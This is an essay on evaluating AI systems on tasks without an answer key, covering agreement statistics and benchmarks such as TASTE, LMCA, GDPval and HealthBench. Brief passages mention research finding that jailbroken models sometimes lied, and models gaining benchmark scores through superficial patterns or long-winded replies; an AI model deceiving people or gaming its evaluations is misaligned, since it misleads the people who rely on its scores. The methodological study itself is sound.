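# Evaluating AI where expert judges disagree and there is no ground truth

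## Tasks without an answer key, and how agreement is measured

Evaluators measure how well an AI system does a task, and for many tasks they have an answer key or something as good as one. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a computer can check a formal proof. But nobody can look up whether a research idea deserves a year of effort, or whether a counsellor's reply was the right one. For tasks like these, evaluators ask experts to grade what the AI produced, and the experts often grade it differently. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) describe this problem in *TASTE*, a test of how well language models (the systems behind chatbots) judge proposals for AI safety research. Human judgement has to serve as the truth on the tasks that are hardest to check, but it is unclear what the truth should be when humans disagree.

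Two of Baig and colleagues' raters, R1 and R2, disagreed in this way. Each read three AI-written proposals, A, B and C, about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. R1 ranked A first, with strong confidence. A was a direct check of whether jailbreaks leave side effects in a model, and she thought it was the simplest step and should come first. She also had not seen papers on it. R2 ranked C first, with weak confidence. He thought A was not very novel, and he cited research in which jailbroken models sometimes lied, which hinted at a signal worth looking for. After they discussed it, R1 gave A and C the same score but kept A nominally ahead, while R2 kept C slightly ahead.

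If an AI model reads A and C and prefers C, it is right by R2's ranking and wrong by R1's. Averaging the two gives it half a mark, but a model that preferred A would get the same, so the pair can't be used to distinguish a good judge from a bad one. The same problem occurs in the finished test, which has 92 pairs of proposals, each with a label from one confident researcher. On 16 of those pairs, other researchers' scores mostly favored the other proposal. Fable 5, an Anthropic model and the best performer on the test, matched the label on nine of the 16 (56%). Measured against the other researchers instead, the same verdicts score 44%. Sixteen pairs are too few to say much about Fable 5, but switching the standard would reverse which verdicts count as correct on any number of such pairs.

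### Why the key is missing

Ground truth is a correct answer that can be established without relying on anyone's judgement. A task is verifiable if a test, a proof or a measurement can check its result, and unverifiable if, for now, only someone's judgement can grade it. The verifiability gap is the difference between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and how well it does on unverifiable ones.

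A program can score a task even when the task has no verifiable answer, because the stored answer it checks against may be an opinion. On *TASTE*, for example, a program can mark a model's choices, but each mark rests on one researcher's preference. The share of benchmarks that a program can score therefore doesn't show how many have verifiable answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing language models. It found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, meaning that a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to a stored one. Only 17.1% used a language model as a grader, and 13.0% used human ratings.

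Sometimes a correct answer exists but takes a lot of work to find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists graded 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They first judged whether each criticism was correct, that is, whether the problem existed in the paper or the reviewer had misread it. The answer is in the manuscript, its supplementary files or its code. The grading took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, and a scientist who hurries will sometimes get it wrong. Still, when two scientists disagree about whether a paper reports a certain control experiment, at least one of them has made a mistake.

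In other cases no amount of effort will produce the answer yet. The researchers behind *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models a snapshot of the scientific literature frozen at 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. Nobody could have bought that comparison in 2025. (It answers the question of what researchers went on to do. Whether they chose well is a further question.)

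There may also be no single correct answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists who accepted a criticism as correct then judged whether it was significant, meaning that acting on it would meaningfully improve the paper. Two scientists can agree that an error bar is missing but disagree about whether that is significant. One of them may be wrong, but it is hard to name a fact that would show it.

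A single dispute can involve all of these kinds of question. R1 and R2 could have looked up whether earlier papers had already covered proposal A. An experiment might later show whether C would find its signal. Neither a search nor an experiment could settle how much a lack of novelty should count against a sensible first step. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their raters and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The rest came from confusing text, doubt about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt, and a mix of other causes. These shares are rough, since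 the sorting was itself a judgement without an answer key. They still suggest that a plain accuracy figure mixes different kinds of disagreement, because a model that sides with the researcher who misread the text has made an error, while a model that sides with one of two people who value novelty differently may not have.

### Agreement beyond chance

Without an answer key, evaluators can still measure reliability, which is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. This percentage includes agreement by chance, so two raters who each toss a coin will agree about half the time.

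The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. His statistic, kappa, is the agreement that raters reach beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have reached beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned those answers to cases at random.

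If two raters say yes or no to each of 100 research proposals, and they both say yes to 20, both say no to 60, and disagree on 20, their observed agreement is 80%. Suppose each rater is the lone yes on ten of the disagreements. Each then says yes 30% of the time and no 70%, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of proposals and both say no on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

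If good proposals are rarer, the raters might both say yes to 5, both say no to 75, and split on 20 as before. They still agree on 80%, but each now says yes only 15% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa drops to about 0.22.

| | Both yes | Both no | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes is fairly common | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
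| Yes is rare | 5 | 75 | 20 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |

So kappa depends on the base rate, the proportion of cases that fall into each category. Correcting for chance agreement is still useful. For example, a model could answer no to every proposal in the lower row without reading any of them. It would agree with each rater on 85% of the cases, more than the two raters agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

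Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect with real data. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and judged from each eye whether the dog was fit for breeding. On the left eyes they agreed in 53 of 60 cases (88%), but in 52 of those 53 both said yes, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the agreements to 27 yes and 26 no and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. On the right eyes almost every verdict was also yes, but the specialists disagreed on only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91. Kappa can therefore be high when almost all verdicts are the same, but each disagreement lowers it more than it would if the verdicts were evenly split.

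In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases in which raters agreed almost perfectly but kappa was low, as Gwet recounts in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*. Statisticians have since offered several replacements. Kowalska and colleagues discuss one that doubles the observed agreement and subtracts 1. This gives 0.77 for the left eyes and 0.60 for both rows of the table. It removes the dependence on base rates, but it also hides a difference between the rows. When one rater says yes, the other agrees in 20 of 30 cases in the upper row and 5 of 15 in the lower row. The raters in the lower row are worse at agreeing on what a good proposal is, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know.

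It seems better to report agreement separately for each category beside kappa, which is another of the options Kowalska and colleagues describe. The formula for yes is twice the number of joint yes verdicts, divided by that same number plus the disagreements, and the formula for no works the same way. On the left eyes the specialists reached 94% for yes and 22% for no: they could hardly agree on which dogs to exclude. None of this makes kappas from different tasks comparable. A kappa of 0.5 from one field and 0.2 from another may reflect how common the rare verdict is as much as how good the experts are. (How high kappa has to be before anyone should rely on the ratings is a separate dispute, with a long history in psychiatry.)

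### Scores on a scale

Basic kappa suits two raters and a choice between categories. People who grade essays or research proposals usually give numbers, and basic kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a miss as a 1 against a 5. For numerical scores the common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the things rated and not from the raters. A standard version, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, treats each score as a sum of four parts: an overall average, an amount for the proposal, an amount for how generous the rater is, and a remainder. Then

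intraclass correlation = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Suppose one grader gives three proposals 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. The variance between proposals is 1. The graders' averages are 4 and 2, so the variance between graders is 2, and there is no residual variance. The intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33, although both graders put the proposals in the same order. If only the order matters, the evaluator can drop the variance between graders from the denominator, and the result is 1. Statisticians call the first, stricter measure absolute agreement and the second consistency. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* uses ratings of attractiveness to explain that the choice depends on how the ratings will be used. Consistency is enough for picking out the highest and lowest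 faces, but picking every face above a fixed score requires absolute agreement, because the raters have to mean the same thing by that score.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the statistic, because a consistency value well above the absolute one shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the statistic and ask researchers to say which one they used, since the forms rest on different assumptions and an intraclass correlation of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the form.

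The intraclass correlation has a version of the base-rate problem, because it depends on how much the proposals vary. If the variance between proposals is 1 and raters and remainder together contribute 0.5, the correlation is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the same raters, being no more careless, score only a shortlist of good proposals whose variance is 0.25, it falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. This is one reason to want a varied sample. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats the suggestion of at least 30 varied observations and three raters. The same effect makes experts look less reliable as the choices get harder, which matters for AI evaluation because the interesting comparisons tend to be between outputs that are all fairly good.

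Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for coding texts, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for categories, ranks or numbers, and for data in which some raters skipped some items. The analyst also chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts, so that on a five-point scale a gap of four points can weigh more than a gap of one. This makes alpha well suited to large rating projects where the raters change. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), for example, 16 volunteers scored how AI developers and outside groups report on the social effects of AI models. The pair of volunteers who double-checked an item changed from item to item, so kappa for two fixed raters does not fit the design. Alpha was 0.75 for reports that accompanied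 a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. Across both sets, the two volunteers gave the same score 85.4% of the time and were within one point of each other 96.2% of the time.

Alpha has the base-rate problem too. For the two rows of the table it is 0.53 and 0.22, nearly the same as kappa. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares how people and language models label the same texts, found the problem in four of the published studies it revisited. In each, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts. The paper also notes that when positive labels are this rare and there are only 100 texts, changing one label can change alpha a great deal.

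### Consistency and correctness

All these statistics compare ratings with other ratings, not with the thing being rated. They therefore measure reliability but not validity, which is how far a rating captures what it is meant to capture. A panel's ratings can be highly reliable and still have very little validity.

To see how, it helps to split a rater's error in two. Rater noise differs from rater to rater or from one occasion to the next: a missed line, a bad afternoon. It shrinks when someone averages many ratings. Shared bias is error that the raters have in common, and averaging does not remove it. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, draws a similar line between noise and bias. A rating then has three parts:

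rating = merit + shared bias + rater noise

The first two parts, merit and shared bias, are common to all raters. When they vary from one proposal to the next, the intraclass correlation counts both as variance between proposals, which is in its numerator. If the members of a panel read carefully but unknowingly graded on length alone, their intraclass correlation would be close to 1, even if length had nothing to do with merit. A shared tendency to mark every proposal one point too high would be even harder to detect, because it wouldn't change any variance. Comparing ratings can show that one grader is harsher than another, but detecting that they are all wrong in the same direction requires outside evidence.

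Low agreement is more informative than high agreement because noise limits how well ratings can correlate with anything else. The expected correlation can be no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is about 0.89 for a reliability of 0.79 and 0.5 for a reliability of 0.25. High agreement raises this limit, but the ratings' validity may still be far below it.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an example from SummEval, a public collection of ratings for 1,600 summaries of news articles written by 16 computer systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) scored every summary from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities, using the same instructions. On coherence, the experts' average score has a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' average 0.83, so both panels are sound by the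 usual standards. Yet the two averages correlate at only 0.04. If the panels had been measuring the same quality, with only independent noise between them, the correlation should have been about 0.81, the square root of 0.79 × 0.83.

Narayanan partly worked out what each panel was responding to. The experts' scores varied with the system that wrote the summary. The crowdworkers agreed with each other well, but their scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system, so they were little use for telling good summarisers from bad ones. This favours the experts for ranking systems, but it does not prove that they were right about coherence, and Narayanan does not claim that it does. The rating procedure also helped the experts' measured agreement, because they rated in two rounds and could see each other's earlier scores in the second. SummEval reports that their alpha rose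 from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Some of that rise may come from experts catching their own mistakes and some from giving way to a colleague, and alpha would look the same either way.

When a language model graded the same summaries for coherence, its scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' and at 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels were reliable, yet an evaluator would have reported a fairly good AI judge after hiring only the experts and a useless one after hiring only the crowdworkers. This is a single dataset, and Narayanan notes that few others would allow the same check, because it needs two separate panels and most projects pay for only one.

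Evidence of validity has to come from something other than agreement among raters. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue this for education, where people label what tutors do to train AI systems. They want researchers to give less weight to kappa and more to whether the labels predict student learning. That works where there is an outcome to predict. A benchmark has what psychologists call construct validity if a high score supports the claim people make from it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. In the same review, two experts independently read each of 46 papers and answered the same 30 questions about how the benchmark worked and what it claimed to measure. Their agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, averaged 0.52.

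## The view that AI should be scored by its agreement with experts

Researchers can check tutoring labels against what students go on to learn. Many other expert judgements have no such outcome available to check against, so the obvious remaining standard is the judgement of experts. On this view, an AI system does well if it judges as experts do or produces work that experts judge to be good. Several of the best-known benchmarks for unverifiable tasks use this standard, whether or not their makers would defend it in principle.

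### The case for experts

The usual alternatives to expert opinion look worse. The SummEval crowdworkers, for example, could hardly tell good summarisers from bad ones. Experts have seen many more cases and can spot mistakes that a layperson would miss. Disagreement between experts shows that their judgement is imprecise, but their ratings still carry information, and averaging them removes some of the noise.

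Society also relies on expert judgement for these same questions. Journals accept papers on reviewers' advice, and patients take drugs because a doctor recommends them. If a doctor's opinion is good enough to guide treatment, it seems odd to call it too weak to grade a chatbot. This suggests that a model which reliably matched the doctor would be about as good as what people now accept, though it doesn't show that the doctor is right.

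The third argument is practical. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that AI training depends on abundant, reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks where no test or proof can provide it. Experts can provide it only slowly, but a model that predicts their verdicts could replace some of their feedback. In one method the paper describes, one model writes a new argument against a text, and a second model rates it using the experts' rubric and their ratings of earlier arguments against the same text. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate. This argument makes the weakest assumption about the experts, which is only that their feedback is worth having.

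### Rating arguments: LMCA

The rated arguments come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It covers what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls conceptual questions. These have no ground truth that anyone can realistically access and no accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

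LMCA now has 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them. Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims the argument attacks were false, and strength is how far the argument refutes those claims. The raters also score correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (material that adds nothing to the argument), whether the argument sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. The overall score starts from centrality times strength, so an argument that completely refutes a claim on which half the position depends starts at 0.5. The rater then adjusts this score for insight, errors and clutter.

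One position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. The first critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique objects that the second premise already implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters could see the first critique's mistake without deciding whether facts can ever imply a moral conclusion.

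To score a model, evaluators have it rate the same arguments as the experts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the score is the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, times 100. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Rating every argument 0.2 too high doesn't lower a model's score. A good reason to ignore such errors is that Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that only a few leading models had a lower average squared error than a rule that gave every argument the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3. But this means a high LMCA score doesn't show that a model's 0.9 means the same as an expert's 0.9.

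More than half of the 1,461 arguments have a rating only from Emery Cooper, so for them "the average of the experts' ratings" is one person's opinion. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other people contributed only about 700 of the 2,140 ratings.

How much this matters depends on how closely other experts agree with her, so the team built a validation set of about 50 arguments to find out. Four to six people rated each argument independently, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their ratings. They were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. In the 2025 release, the raters' first scores were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, on a measure that combines the dimensions and is 0 for perfect agreement. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. Cooper also double-checked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and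 her distance fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI ratings while doing so, but thought they added little. A good part of her initial error therefore seems to have been noise that a second reading removed. The measure somewhat favors the human raters, because the final average includes their own scores and came out of their own discussion.

Cooper and colleagues use the agreement between experts to estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings are noisy. If the highest possible score is the square root of the ratings' reliability, a maximum of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 85.

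The estimate treats differences between raters as noise, so it could mislead if some of those differences are systematic. If Cooper has consistent leanings, a model that learned them could score above 85, while a model that didn't would score lower without being a worse judge. A model could also score well by recognising who wrote an argument. In the 2025 release, model-written arguments were disproportionately weak, and the team's long arguments were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspected that a model could get a strong score "in meaningless ways" by using such patterns.

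### Comparing finished work: GDPval

In *GDPval*, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, professionals judge the model's work, whereas in LMCA the model does the judging. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own past work. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. One task, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band that shows every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

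In each blind comparison, an expert in the same occupation receives the request, any files that came with it, and unlabelled work by models and people, then ranks the work. One comparison takes over an hour. On the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, each model produced three versions and three graders compared each version with a professional's, giving nine comparisons per model on each task. A model's headline score is the share of comparisons it won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models OpenAI tested for the paper, at 47.6%. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

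To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues count a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Then

agreement = 1 − the absolute difference between the two verdicts

Two graders' agreement is scored 1 if they pick the same winner and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Human graders' agreement with each other averaged 70.8%. An automated grader based on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the humans, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the agreement between humans.

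Neither figure corrects for agreement by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the verdicts are ordered, but alpha has a version for ordered scores. By this formula, two human graders who gave the same mix of verdicts at random would agree at least 50% of the time. A correction like kappa's would therefore reduce the human figure to at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42. The same rough calculation gives 0.31 for the automated grader. The five-point gap between the two original figures is about a quarter of the distance between the human figure and 50%.

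Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, partly because bad work is easier to spot and partly because lopsided win rates raise agreement by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each favored it at random that often would agree 78% of the time, ignoring ties.

In a follow-up check, OpenAI showed other experts tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. In 23% of the new ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The most common verdict was that its work was usable but weaker, and in about 29% of ratings the expert judged it bad or catastrophic. A single loss is therefore weak evidence, but a score averaged over nearly two thousand comparisons can still be stable.

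Averaging the graders' judgments doesn't help if they all favor polished documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks but 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides. The formats cover different occupations, which may explain part of the gap. But when OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, in instructions that were mostly about layout and formatting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A GDPval score therefore mixes the quality of the thinking with the quality of the presentation, and the graders decide how much each counts. This isn't clearly a bias, since clients care about layout too.

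Scores have risen since. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives a win rate of 70.9% against professionals for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. More recent figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs the 220 public tasks itself and compares models with each other. It reports the results as Elo ratings, a chess scoring method that turns wins and losses into a single number. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, with Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 25 points either way, so the order of these three is weak evidence of which model is better.

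These ratings don't show whether the models have overtaken professionals, because the leaderboard has no human entry and its scale is fixed by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Language models have also replaced the human graders. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version used a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now specifies a "judge panel". The practical argument for expert agreement supports this substitution, but it is only as good as the evidence that the new judges rank work as professionals would.

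### Grading against a checklist: HealthBench

For HealthBench, also released by OpenAI in 2025, experts wrote down in advance what a good answer should contain. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if meeting it would harm the user. A grader based on GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and the result is a score between 0 and 1.

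Suppose a rubric for grading replies to a user with chest pain gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deducts 8 for advising them to wait until morning. A reply that does only the first earns 10 of 15 possible points, or 0.67. Two doctors will rarely disagree about whether the reply mentioned an ambulance, since that is close to a question of fact. They may well disagree about whether asking how long the pain has lasted deserves 5 points or belongs in the rubric at all. A rubric makes grading more reliable partly by moving the judgements that experts could dispute from the grading to the writing of the rubric.

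OpenAI checked the automated grader against physicians who judged the same replies. It calculated agreement separately for yes and for no, then averaged the two figures, which guards against the base-rate problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other. This result is relative, so it would hold whether the physicians agreed on nearly everything or only slightly more than chance. The comparison also does not test the choice of criteria or their weights.

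LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a results tracker, lists a top score of 57.0 out of 100, for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The score includes an adjustment for length, because long-winded replies can earn extra points. There is also a later version, HealthBench Professional.

### When the experts are wrong

The main objection to scoring AI by its agreement with experts is that it rewards imitation of whichever experts the evaluator chose, and can't credit a model for being right when they are wrong. One of the LMCA arguments illustrates the problem. The position is that lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, and, according to the critique, it is odd to call only the second one unfree. Cooper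 rated the critique 0.35 overall, while the three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

If only Cooper had rated this argument, a model that agreed with the other three would have been marked down. If all four were wrong, the score could not reveal it, and a model that noticed a flaw they had missed would score the same as one that had misread the text.

GDPval and HealthBench are less exposed to this problem. A model can beat the professional's work on GDPval, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models outscored physicians' own replies on HealthBench. But a model can outscore experts only in ways that the graders or rubric writers recognise. A treatment plan that improves on current practice by departing from it could still score lower than a conventional one.

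Cooper and colleagues reply that raters can judge arguments without settling conclusions. They note that few large philosophical debates have ever ended, but both sides often accept the same arguments as important, which is why philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it struggles with infinite amounts of happiness. A utilitarian and her opponent can agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant to a text that defends utilitarianism only for finite cases. A model can therefore reject a rater's conclusions and still score well. The rubric also gives no credit for deference, so an argument that merely reports what most philosophers think gets a strength of 0.

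The validation set gives this reply some support. After discussion, the raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. They narrowed the vast majority of large disagreements to 0.3 or less. The three that stayed large were about how to read a text, how far a position already accounted for the criticism, and how compelling an intuition was.

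The reply works less well when an argument depends on the disputed conclusion. If a text rests on the assumption that God exists and the critique is that he doesn't, the raters have to take a side. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but they accept that other raters might have produced a different result. The raters were a small group, most of whom were building the dataset together, and any leanings they shared would not have shown up as disagreement.

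LMCA does have one way to credit a model for being right when an expert's first opinion was wrong. Cooper reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest AI raters and could add a revised rating if she found that she had overlooked something. The model gets credit only if she can recognise her mistake on a second look.

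## The view that disagreement is error around a right answer

Some of Cooper's apparent disagreement with the other LMCA raters disappeared when she double-checked her ratings. One view is that most expert disagreement is like this. Experts misread texts, get tired and don't know all the relevant work, so when two of them disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake. On this view, a better answer exists, and evaluators should try to recover it before they score any AI against the experts. They can estimate from the ratings which experts to believe, or get the experts to find and correct their own mistakes.

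### Estimating who is right

The classic method for estimating which raters to believe comes from medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the true answer.

Part of the method is a calculation about a single item. Suppose Ruth is right 90% of the time, while Sam and Tom are each right 60% of the time. An evaluator asks which of two proposals is better. Ruth says A, and Sam and Tom both say B. If A is better, Ruth got it right and the other two got it wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability of the same three answers is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, then

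probability that A is better = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80

B wins the majority vote. Over many items, the majority of these three raters would be right about 79% of the time, which is less often than Ruth alone.

An evaluator without an answer key doesn't know how accurate Ruth, Sam and Tom are, so the method has to estimate their accuracy too. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and counts how often each rater disagrees with them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable answer to each item, uses the new answers to recalculate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

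This looks circular, but the raters' agreement with each other does carry information about their accuracy. Suppose two raters make their mistakes independently and are right with probabilities p and q, whichever answer is correct. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Ruth agrees with Sam on 58% of items and with Tom on 58%, while Sam and Tom agree on only 52%. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes Ruth and 0.04 for Sam and Tom. Multiplying the values for Ruth's two pairs and dividing by 0.04 gives 0.64, which is (2p − 1)² for Ruth, so her accuracy is 0.9. Her accuracy is higher than theirs because Sam and Tom each agree with her more than with each other.

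The estimate needs a lot of data. On 100 items, Sam and Tom's agreement could easily come out at 47% instead of 52%, and the calculation would then have no solution. The estimate also needs raters who mostly do better than chance, because three raters who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as Ruth, Sam and Tom do. If too many raters reliably give wrong answers, the method "cannot separate the truth from the lies", as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) write in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*.

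The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each category. It can therefore still use a rater who says yes too readily, by giving little weight to her yes and a lot to her no. Passonneau and Carpenter tried it on the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. They collected up to 25 crowdworkers' labels per sentence for 45 words. For most sentences the method identified one sense with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This is good evidence that the right answer can be recovered even when agreement is low, at least where a word in a sentence usually has one best sense.

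Research proposals fit the method less well. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the original version doesn't describe real rating data well, and add an estimate of how hard each item is. *AGORA* (2026), which presents a method for pooling ratings from AI judges, points out that sorting items into classes is also the wrong model if quality is a matter of degree.

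### When raters make the same mistakes

The method depends on independent errors, meaning that among items with the same correct answer, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose Sam and Tom trained under the same supervisor and now always give the same answer, though each is still right only 60% of the time and still agrees with Ruth on 58% of items. The same calculation now puts Sam and Tom's accuracy at 100% and Ruth's at 58%. Nothing in the ratings would reveal the error, because three raters who really had those accuracies would produce the same pattern of agreement.

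This can happen even without a common teacher, because some items are hard for everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

In medicine, researchers can sometimes check such estimates against a better test. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) gives an example in which 666 people took three quick hearing tests and a more reliable one that was treated as the truth. The table compares the quick tests' error rates with the rates that a Dawid-Skene-type method estimated from the quick tests alone.

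| Hearing test | False positives, estimated | False positives, actual | False negatives, estimated | False negatives, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimates are too low, some by a factor of three. Spencer explains that, under fairly general conditions, the method in effect picks the hidden grouping that makes the tests' errors look smallest. The data come from Pepe and Janes (2007), who write in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* that such estimates "clearly have no basis" when errors aren't independent.

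Spencer also discusses an attempt to estimate how often juries are wrong, using 411 burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s for which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. By these estimates, juries convicted about 1% of the defendants they should have acquitted and acquitted 19% of those they should have convicted. Spencer doubts that the errors were independent, since evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. He points out that it isn't obvious what the right verdict is when the defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it. The statistics don't resolve this, because they assume that each case has a right answer without specifying what it is.

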